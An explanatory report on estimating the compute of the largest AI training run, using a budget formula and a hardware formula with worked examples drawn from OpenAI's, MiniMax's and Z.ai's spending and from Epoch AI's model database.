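# Estimating the size of the largest AI training run from total compute, its concentration in one run, and the need for a connected cluster

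## What is being estimated, and the formula

A training run is the computation that turns data into an AI model. Thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips work on one job for weeks or months, adjusting the model's numerical parameters step by step. The size of the run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) they perform. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The largest training run of a period is the one that uses the most FLOP.

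Forecasters care about this number because models trained with more compute (computation and the machines that supply it) tend to perform better and have more advanced capabilities. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, gives this tendency as its reason for measuring compute. The link is loose, since better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, but a forecast of what AI will do in three years usually includes a forecast of the largest run.

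Training compute also matters to legislators, who use it to decide which models to regulate. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 FLOP, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, so the largest runs of 2026 surely exceed all these thresholds. Estimating their size shows how far a fixed threshold has fallen behind. The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the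 Commission had not committed to updating it.

Developers seldom publish how much compute their training runs use, but when they publish a model's design, an outsider can count the operations directly. For a standard language model, the count is about 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In its guidelines for developers under the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method wherever the details are available, according to *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills gaps in its database. Those details are usually unavailable for the largest models and don't yet exist for future runs. Epoch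 AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores instead, but such estimates can't be used to study how compute affects those scores. The remaining option is to estimate compute from the chips, or from money and electricity as proxies for them.

### Operations, rates and chips

FLOP, an amount of computation, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

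No real job keeps a chip at its peak speed for a week, because chips have to wait for data from memory and for results from other chips. Utilization is the fraction of the peak that a job achieves. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. In an earlier account of the method, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models, though they were uncertain about the best value. At 30% utilization, the A100 performs about 6 × 10^19 FLOP in a week.

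A chip's peak speed depends on number precision. The same chip does about twice as many operations per second in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, as in BF16, which uses 16. The Nvidia H100's peak is roughly 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 989 trillion in BF16. Epoch AI and the Commission both count an operation in either format as one FLOP, so a developer that moves a run from BF16 to FP8 at the same utilization doubles its FLOP on the same chips in the same number of days. An outsider who guesses the wrong format is off by a factor of two, before any other errors.

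Fleets mix chips of several makes, so estimators convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. This is still a count of chips, and to convert it to FLOP the estimator has to choose a number format, a utilization and a length of time.

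### One model, several stages

Developers train a model in stages. The first and traditionally the largest is pretraining, which uses broad, general data. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. The estimate can change a good deal depending on whether "the run" means pretraining alone or all the stages.

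Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. That was sensible at the time, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and leaving it out could now miss a large part of the total.

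Legal definitions, by contrast, group the original training run with later training. California's threshold covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary. The European Commission counts from the start of the large pretraining run and treats everything the same developer does downstream of it as work on the same model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly counts V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek post-trained from it, as one model.

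Following that practice, this report defines a training run as a single job or a continued series of jobs on one model, and its size as the total compute used across all stages. The definition excludes small experimental runs before pretraining and later fine-tuning by another company. A run can therefore keep growing after the model's release and span more than one calendar year. If a run began the year before release, assigning all of it to the release year counts some of the previous year's computation against the release year's compute budget.

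### From total compute to one run

The budget formula begins with all the AI computation in the world over a period, usually a year, and narrows it down:

**largest run = world compute × developer's share × training share × run concentration × contiguity factor**

World compute is measured in FLOP. The developer's share is the fraction of world compute that one company uses, which can differ widely from the fraction it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, while Google rents out a large portion of its chips or uses them outside its AI laboratory. The training share is the fraction of the developer's compute that goes into training models, released or not, rather than serving customers or doing other research. Run concentration is the fraction of that training compute that goes into the largest run.

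The last factor, contiguity, is the fraction of the compute intended for a run that the developer can connect for it. It equals one when the developer can connect all of that compute. It can be lower because the chips in a training job must exchange results constantly, and a developer may have enough chips for a run but too little network capacity between their locations to use them together.

An estimator who knows the developer's own compute can start there and drop the first two factors.

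The hardware formula begins with the machines:

**largest run = connected chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds**

This is one of the two methods the European Commission describes for developers that have to report. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. Epoch AI illustrates the method with OpenAI's 2020 image model iGPT-L, which took about as much work as 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips do in one day. At 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed 30% utilization, that gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. To project future runs, Epoch AI uses a version of the formula based on money, multiplying spending on the cluster by FLOP/s per dollar and by duration.

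As a hypothetical example of how the two formulas relate, suppose the world has an average of 10 million H100e at work during a year. If each has a BF16 peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at one-third utilization, it performs about 10^22 FLOP over the year's roughly 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. The world total is then about 10^29 FLOP.

| Factor | Invented value | FLOP left |
|---|---|---|
| World compute | 10 million H100e for a year | 10^29 |
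| Developer's share | 10% | 10^28 |
| Training share | 50% | 5 × 10^27 |
| Run concentration | 20% | 10^27 |
| Contiguity factor | 0.5 | 5 × 10^26 |

The size of the run can also be calculated from the hardware. The developer's largest connected cluster holds 200,000 H100e and trains for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. This gives 200,000 × 10^15 × 1/3 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as before.

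The two agree by construction. The developer wanted a run of 10^27 FLOP, which in 90 days would take nearly 400,000 connected chips. It has about half that many, so the contiguity factor is 0.5. The hardware formula, with the largest connected cluster and the longest time the developer will wait, gives the maximum size of the run, whatever the budget. If the cluster held 600,000 chips, that maximum would be about 1.6 × 10^27, and the budget would instead limit the run to 10^27. Time matters as much as the number of chips. With 180 days instead of 90, the original 200,000 chips could do the whole 10^27, and the contiguity factor would be one. A contiguity factor is therefore incomplete without a duration.

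An estimator can also count the same obstacle twice. If run concentration is taken from a past run, any trouble connecting chips has already lowered it. In the example, an outsider looking back would see a run of 5 × 10^26 out of a total of 5 × 10^27, a concentration of 10%. Applying the contiguity factor of 0.5 to that would wrongly halve the estimate.

### Four traps

Multiplying a developer's year-end chip count by twelve months overstates its compute for the year, because fleets grow quickly. OpenAI's capacity went from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If growth was steadily exponential, the average over 2025 was about 1.1 gigawatts, and using the year-end figure overstates the year by a factor of 1.7. The gap is wider when capacity is measured in H100 equivalents, because newer chips do more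 computation per watt. Epoch AI's central estimates rise from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, which implies an average of about 0.9 million, roughly half the year-end figure. A cluster's share of the developer's chips can likewise overstate a run's share of annual compute. In the invented example, the big site holds a fifth of the developer's million chips but works on the run for only a quarter of the year, so the run uses 5% of the developer's annual compute.

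**Spending shares can differ from FLOP shares.** Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, but at the end of that year it had about 75% as much electrical capacity. Epoch AI offers several possible reasons. Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, which would be a stock-and-flow problem because the spending covers a year and the capacity a single date. Its fleet also has many cheaper chips designed by Google and Amazon, the chips may differ in efficiency, or the accounting may differ. Some of the gap may also be error, because the capacity figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote to its own investors about a competitor. An estimator who substituted one ratio for the other would be off by a factor of 1.8.

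**R&D compute includes more than training compute.** It also covers experiments, evaluations and generating synthetic data (training material produced by models). Published shares may refer to either quantity, and the two shares being multiplied must refer to the same one. Suppose a developer uses 50% of its compute for training and 75% for all R&D, and plans to put 20% of its training compute into its largest run. That run would use 10% of total compute (50% × 20%). Multiplying 20% by the R&D share instead gives 15%, which is 50% too high.

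The European Commission tells developers to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes compute for failed experiments, evaluations, research that helped only through lessons people learned from it, and auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning. A developer's reported figure can therefore exceed what the hardware formula gives for the training job itself.

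**Run concentration is the largest run's share of its own developer's training compute.** Another common statistic is the largest run's share of the compute used to train all the models that all developers released that year. Epoch AI's projections of how many models will pass a legal threshold rest on market-wide data of this kind. Both statistics are percentages and can be confused. Suppose the invented run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP came in a year when all released models together took 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Its share of the market's compute is 25%. Mistaking that for run concentration and applying it to the developer's 5 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute would give 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, two and a half times the run's true size.

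### How errors combine

Every factor in the budget formula is uncertain, and multiplying the factors multiplies their errors. Logarithms make this tractable, because they turn a product into a sum. If the factors are independent, the squared logarithmic errors add:

**(ln G)² = (ln g₁)² + (ln g₂)² + … + (ln gₙ)²**

Each g is the factor by which one input could be off in either direction, at a chosen confidence level, and G is the corresponding factor for the result. The rule is exact for variances, and it also holds for ranges when the logarithmic errors are normally distributed.

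Suppose the estimator in the example knows world compute to within a factor of 1.3, run concentration to within a factor of 2, and each of the other three inputs to within a factor of 1.5. The result is good to within a factor of about 2.8, so the run lies between roughly 1.8 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate would be off by a factor of 8.8 if every error reached its limit in the same direction, but independent errors rarely do. Run concentration is the least certain input, so knowing it exactly would reduce the factor from 2.8 to 2.1, while knowing world compute exactly would reduce it only to 2.7.

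The errors in the factors are often not independent, and they can either cancel or compound. If the estimator calculated the developer's share by dividing the developer's chips by the world's, an overestimate of the world's total lowers the share by the same proportion, and the two errors cancel. If the training share and the run concentration both come from one leaked budget, misreading it may bias both in the same direction, and the simple rule then gives too narrow a range.

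Epoch AI handles such complications with Monte Carlo simulation, which randomly draws a value for each uncertain input, combines the values, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the middle 90% of the results. The method can link inputs that move together. It can also include lopsided uncertainties, such as whether OpenAI's gigawatts refer to the computing equipment alone (Epoch AI gives this a 90% probability) or to whole facilities, including cooling. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the simulation gives 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, which is within a factor of 1.4 of the central estimate. This range covers only uncertainty about the size of the fleet, not about the share of it used to train one model.

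Epoch AI uses much wider ranges for the compute of individual models. It labels an estimate "confident" if the 90% range is within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of about 31. It gives its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. That figure relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. The European Commission, by contrast, expects developers to know their own totals to within 30%.

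## What OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on final training runs

Run concentration is hard to estimate because developers seldom publish the cost of their largest runs or the research budgets that funded them. Three companies are partial exceptions. The press reported OpenAI's compute spending for 2024, and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their accounts when they went public in January 2026. For each company, Epoch AI estimated the cost of training its released models and divided that by the company's spending on R&D compute. The share was under a quarter at all three, and under a tenth at OpenAI.

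### OpenAI's bill for 2024

OpenAI rented its chips from Microsoft in 2024, so its cloud bill covers nearly all the compute it had. That September, OpenAI showed investors a breakdown of the bill, which The Information and The New York Times reported: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for customers) and $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years".

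The last item is a $1 billion amortized charge, so it covers only one year's share of a larger cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and all R&D compute at $5 billion. It combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes between them. Inference brings the total to $6.8 billion, or about $7 billion.

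These figures were partly projections, because a quarter of the year remained, and they came from a company seeking investment. Audited accounts surfaced later. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports R&D expenses of $7.81 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion for 2024, and TechSpot gives the same numbers. Both amounts include costs other than compute, such as salaries, so they are compatible with the smaller leaked figures. The accounts don't show the amortization period, because they would record only the year's charge. If that period was four years, R&D compute was $7 billion.

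Anthropic's IPO filing also offers some evidence on how far to trust leaked totals. The press reported $6.8 billion for 2025, while *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the filing gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. If the two figures cover the same things, the press figure was about 7% too low, a small error by the standards of this subject.

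Epoch AI then had to decide which models OpenAI's 2024 spending had paid for. Developers release a model some months after they start paying to train it, so Epoch AI shifted the window by a quarter and counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. These include GPT-4o, the first reasoning models, the video generator Sora Turbo and the largest of the group, GPT-4.5. This rule is rough, but it probably works for GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI thinks its training run lasted from May to September 2024, all within the spending year. The estimate covers only the final runs. The smaller "derisking" runs that OpenAI used to prepare for them count as research.

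Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train GPT-4.5 than about how many FLOP the training took, so it estimated the cost directly from the number of chips, the number of days and the rental price. It gave each input a 10th and a 90th percentile. The middle values below are the geometric means of the two.

| Input | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
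| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

Multiplying the middle values gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of $400 million. If the three errors are independent, combining them gives a range of roughly $200 million to $750 million between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The chip count is the weakest input. It comes from satellite images of one Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another group's estimate for that site, but Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the run needed more than one cluster.

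Epoch AI guessed the FLOP for the other models and converted them to dollars. It used wide ranges of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, 10^24 to 10^25 for GPT-4o mini, and 10^24 to 10^26 for Sora Turbo. It assumed that the reasoning models took 1% to 30% of the compute of their underlying models, and that other updates of GPT-4o took 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's. These estimates add up to about $80 million. Their uncertainty has a limited effect on the total for all final runs because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it. If the $80 million were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total would still be between $440 million and $560 million.

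These estimates give several different percentages, depending on what goes above and below the line.

| Spending in 2024 | GPT-4.5's final run ($400 million) | All final runs of released models ($480 million) |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI labelled training ($3 billion) | 13% | 16% |
| R&D compute ($5 billion) | 8% | 9.6% |
| All compute ($6.8 billion) | 6% | 7% |

Epoch AI's published comparisons use the 9.6%, the share of R&D spending that went into finished models. Someone estimating the largest run needs the GPT-4.5 column, which gives 8% of R&D compute or 6% of all the compute OpenAI rented. Applying the 9.6% to total compute spending would overstate the run by about 60%. The 13% is the closest to run concentration in the narrow sense, but it depends on a label that OpenAI uses without defining.

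The 8% estimate is uncertain. With R&D compute fixed at $5 billion, the range for GPT-4.5's cost gives a share of 4–15%. A four-year amortization period would lower the central value to just under 6%. The separate 6% share of all compute is based on OpenAI's own spending, which presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

### GPT-4.5 in FLOP

The same 185 million chip-hours would yield 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the H100's BF16 peak. At the usual 30–50% utilization, they yield between 2 × 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

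Yet Epoch AI has listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, between a third and a fifth of that. It estimated this figure from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knew, and used the curve to estimate compute from GPT-4.5's score. It then took the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested the method on withheld models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range that reached a factor of 5. It labels the GPT-4.5 figure "low-precision".

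The hardware estimate deserves more weight here. Utilization would have to be just under 10% for 185 million chip-hours to produce only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Even with chips and days both at their 10th percentiles, 30% utilization gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The benchmark estimate is also likely to be too low for GPT-4.5, because the method infers size from performance and many people found the model disappointing for its size. Poor utilization across several clusters could still explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

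### A smaller run from a larger budget

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chip fleet quadrupled that year. If the largest run always took 8% of R&D compute, GPT-5 would have used more than GPT-4.5.

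The explanation in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) begins with post-training, which had usually taken only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these methods made extra post-training compute far more productive. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and took around a hundredth as much extra compute.

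Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could reach the same level, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The exact saving is uncertain and varies by benchmark.

That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. Epoch AI thinks the company didn't have time to apply the same methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size and do better still. Post-training at a new scale requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, as well as tasks and data that people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that influenced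 the decision.

Josh You, an analyst who estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. The run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which the analyst called "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, inference already took 44% of the company's compute, so the run would have left almost nothing for experiments. But half the chips for three months is only an eighth of a year's compute, and less if the fleet is growing. A developer that trains for about three months at a time would therefore find it hard to use much more than 10% of its annual compute on one run, even if it neglected everything else it does.

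The share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that went to a single final training run probably fell by about half from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI had expected that spending to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but audited accounts show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025. Zitron takes this to be mostly the cost of training models. If GPT-5's final run cost less than GPT-4.5's $400 million, it took under 4% of the 2025 total. Applying the 2024 share of 8% to that total would have predicted a run of about $850 million, more than twice the cost of GPT-4.5's.

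The 4% figure is uncertain. Reinforcement learning performs fewer operations per chip-hour than pretraining, so a run with fewer FLOP isn't necessarily proportionally cheaper. OpenAI may also have had a larger run under way in 2025 that it released later or never released. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so counting runs by release year would wrongly count its cost against the 2025 budget.

The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to R&D also fell. It was about 74% in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that spending was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If the largest run had stayed at 8% of R&D compute, this alone would have cut its share of all compute from 6% to 4%. The drop may have been smaller, because nearly two-thirds of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for R&D and cost of revenue in 2025 was for R&D.

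Concentration will not necessarily keep falling. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon use as much compute as pretraining, and further growth would require a larger run overall. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs for that reason. But GPT-5 gives reason to doubt estimates that multiply one year's concentration by a growing budget. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, budgets are growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If concentration were fixed, the largest run would have to grow at the same rate.

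### Two prospectuses from Hong Kong

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on January 8, 2026, and MiniMax listed a day later. Both are small compared with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported 2025 revenues of $105 million for Z.ai and $79 million for MiniMax. Z.ai earns most of its money by installing models on business customers' premises, while MiniMax earns most of its money from consumer apps, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026).

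Companies that list in Hong Kong have to publish detailed accounts, and both prospectuses include spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these amounts with the cost of training each company's models. They kept the one-quarter lag from the OpenAI estimate. Since both companies publish most of their models, the FLOP for most final runs were available or could be worked out, and only the price was missing:

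**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The expression in brackets is the number of operations a chip performs in an hour. Dividing the FLOP by it gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by the price per chip-hour gives the cost in dollars.

Denain and Wu based peak speed on Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100's peak in BF16 but has slower memory and slower links between chips, so they assumed a low utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. They assumed a price of $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. At the geometric mean of each range, 10^24 FLOP takes 1.2 million chip-hours and costs about $2.6 million. The two ranges together make that cost uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.

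The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The middle of the second range is about a third of the middle of the first, so with the second range the same number of operations would cost about three times as much. The choice of range would greatly affect the estimate for a model whose developer had put most of its compute into reinforcement learning.

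They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 50,000 draws, treating each range as the 10th to 90th percentile of a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve). In each draw they used the same price and utilization for all models, because they thought these depend more on the market and the period than on the individual model. This makes the resulting ranges wider, because with separate values for each model, an overestimate for one would have tended to offset an underestimate for another.

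| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 – September 2025 | July 2024 – June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on all final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of all final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Largest run's share of R&D compute | 8% | about 13% | below 12.3% |

MiniMax's result depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax hadn't published enough to calculate the model's cost directly, so Denain and Wu estimated a median of $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They justify this mainly by arguing that Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and developers tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. The median gives the 13% in the table, and the range corresponds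 to shares from under 4% to 36%. Denain and Wu describe the $18 million as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for the year, but it is more than half of the $32 million implied by 22.6%. Medians from a simulation need not add up exactly, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the second digit.

Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for all final runs drops to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%. This is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but not the experiments that led to them from the denominator.

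The denominators also have problems. Epoch AI's separate breakdown from the prospectuses lists MiniMax's R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025 as $142 million, slightly more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu give for those nine months plus the preceding quarter. If the two figures measure the same thing, they can't both be right. If the nine-month figure is correct and spending in the preceding quarter was half the 2025 quarterly average, the twelve months cost about $166 million and MiniMax's share falls to around 19%.

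The same breakdown puts Z.ai's spending at $183 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the $216 million for the previous half-year. Because spending rose so steeply, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed lag between spending and release. If Z.ai typically spent the money two quarters before a release instead of one, the same models would be matched to considerably less spending, and the share on final runs would be higher than 12.3%. Counting Z.ai's own equipment would lower the share, because the $216 million includes only what it paid outside suppliers for compute, and it also has some equipment of its own.

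MiniMax and Z.ai spend a smaller share of their compute budgets on serving customers than OpenAI does. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent 79% of its compute budget on R&D in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent 95% in the first half of the year. The final training run for Hailuo 02 would then account for around 10% of MiniMax's total compute spending, compared with 6% for GPT-4.5 at OpenAI.

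### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A frontier company has to find out which ideas work at scale, and most of the ideas it tries will fail. A company some way behind can learn from published papers, rumors, the leaders' products, or just knowing that something is possible, so it should be able to skip many of those failures and put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs. If so, an estimator should assume a higher concentration for followers than for leaders.

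MiniMax seems to fit the hypothesis, and there is some independent evidence that it learned from a leader. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to use as training material. But without the video model Hailuo, MiniMax's share is about the same as Z.ai's, which is hardly above OpenAI's. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore depends on Hailuo, whose cost is uncertain. Denain and Wu call their results inconclusive, which seems right.

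Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is an essay on whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. It treats MiniMax and Z.ai as evidence against large savings from following the leaders, since both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A developer who knows that a rival has built a reasoning model still doesn't know which of many training recipes will reproduce it, and finding out takes compute. Leaders also read followers' papers, so they save some experiments too.

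Another weakness of the hypothesis is that copying can shrink the final run too. Training on a stronger model's outputs lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute, perhaps several times less by Epoch AI's tentative estimate. The essay puts the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model it followed. If experiments and final runs both shrink, the ratio between them could rise or fall, and a follower that spends the same share of its compute on the final run as a leader might still be saving a lot of compute.

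MiniMax's share may be high simply because it trains large video models alongside its language models, and so has more final runs to pay for. The extra runs raise the share of spending that goes to all final runs combined without raising the share that goes to the largest one.

The safest finding from just three companies is the one in Denain and Wu's title, that most R&D compute spending went to something other than the final training runs of released models. This was true at all three, even though they had different regulators and customers, and OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. The largest run can't exceed the total for all final runs, so it also took less than half of each company's R&D compute spending, provided the companies released their largest models. Denain and Wu think they probably did.

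Each of the three cases covers a single period, so they provide little evidence about how concentration changes over time. They also provide little evidence about developers that own their chips, and only OpenAI was at the frontier. The estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai assume the same prices and utilization, so an error in either assumption would shift both estimates together and make them look more consistent than they are.

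Anthropic is a rough fourth case. According to press reports, it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released that year, took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At 40% utilization and $2.12 per H100-hour, such a run would cost $75–300 million, or 2–7% of that spending. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic trains partly on chips not made by Nvidia and may have done a larger run that year, but the result is roughly similar to OpenAI's figures.

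### Spending shares and FLOP shares

All these percentages are shares of money. If every chip-hour costs the same, they are also shares of chip time. They aren't shares of the operations performed, because final runs and experiments use chips with different efficiency. A team preparing a final run works hard to keep the hardware busy for months. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and idle time between one test and the next, as Denain and Wu point out, so a dollar spent on them usually buys fewer FLOP. The conversion is:

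**FLOP share = s × u₁ ÷ (s × u₁ + (1 − s) × u₂)**

Here s is the run's share of spending, u₁ is its utilization and u₂ is the average utilization of the rest of the budget. GPT-4.5 accounted for 8% of OpenAI's R&D spending. If the run achieved 40% utilization and the rest of R&D averaged 30%, GPT-4.5 accounted for about 10% of the R&D operations. If the rest averaged 20%, it accounted for 15%, nearly double its share of spending.

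The correction can also lower the final run's share. A final run that is mostly reinforcement learning might average only 10% utilization. If the rest of the compute averaged 20%, an 8% share of spending would be about 4% of the FLOP. As developers move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the FLOP share of their largest runs could fall even if the spending share stays the same.

The right share to use depends on whether the estimator measured the total in GPU time or in FLOP. OpenAI's $6.8 billion would have rented 3.2 billion H100-hours at $2.12 per hour. GPT-4.5 accounted for 6% of the spending, and 6% of those hours at 40% utilization comes to about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the estimator instead converted all the hours to FLOP at an assumed average utilization of 20% and then took 6%, the result would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, half the size of the run, because 6% is the run's share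 of spending, not of FLOP.

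## The largest run's share of all released models' training compute

Estimates for single developers depend on leaks and prospectuses, but there is a longer record for the market as a whole because Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of hundreds of released models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used that record to forecast how many models will pass legal thresholds such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP. Their forecast required an assumption about the largest run's share of the compute used to train all models released each year. This "largest model share" is usually well above the 6–10% shares within OpenAI alone, because the total excludes compute for experiments and serving customers.

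### What the share has been

Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies if it is highly cited, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, advanced the state of the art, or has clear historical importance. They fitted their forecast to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023 that had compute estimates, and left out 2024 because the database was still missing many of that year's smaller models.

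| Year | Largest recorded model | Largest model share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNet-101, an image classifier | 78% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | 46% |
| 2022 | Minerva 540B, Google's mathematics model | 15% |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model at the time | 37% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, from OpenAI | about 10% |

The 2023 figure comes from dividing Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP by a recorded total of 1.35 × 10^26. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP shows roughly what made up the rest. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 Turbo took 2.2 × 10^25, and Inflection-2 took 1.0 × 10^25. That leaves about 3.2 × 10^25 for all other models that year combined.

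The estimate for Gemini Ultra is rough, since it combines benchmark scores with partial information about the hardware. If the true figure were half the estimate, the share would be 23%, and if it were twice the estimate, the share would be 54%. The share changes by less than a factor of two because the run is also part of the total.

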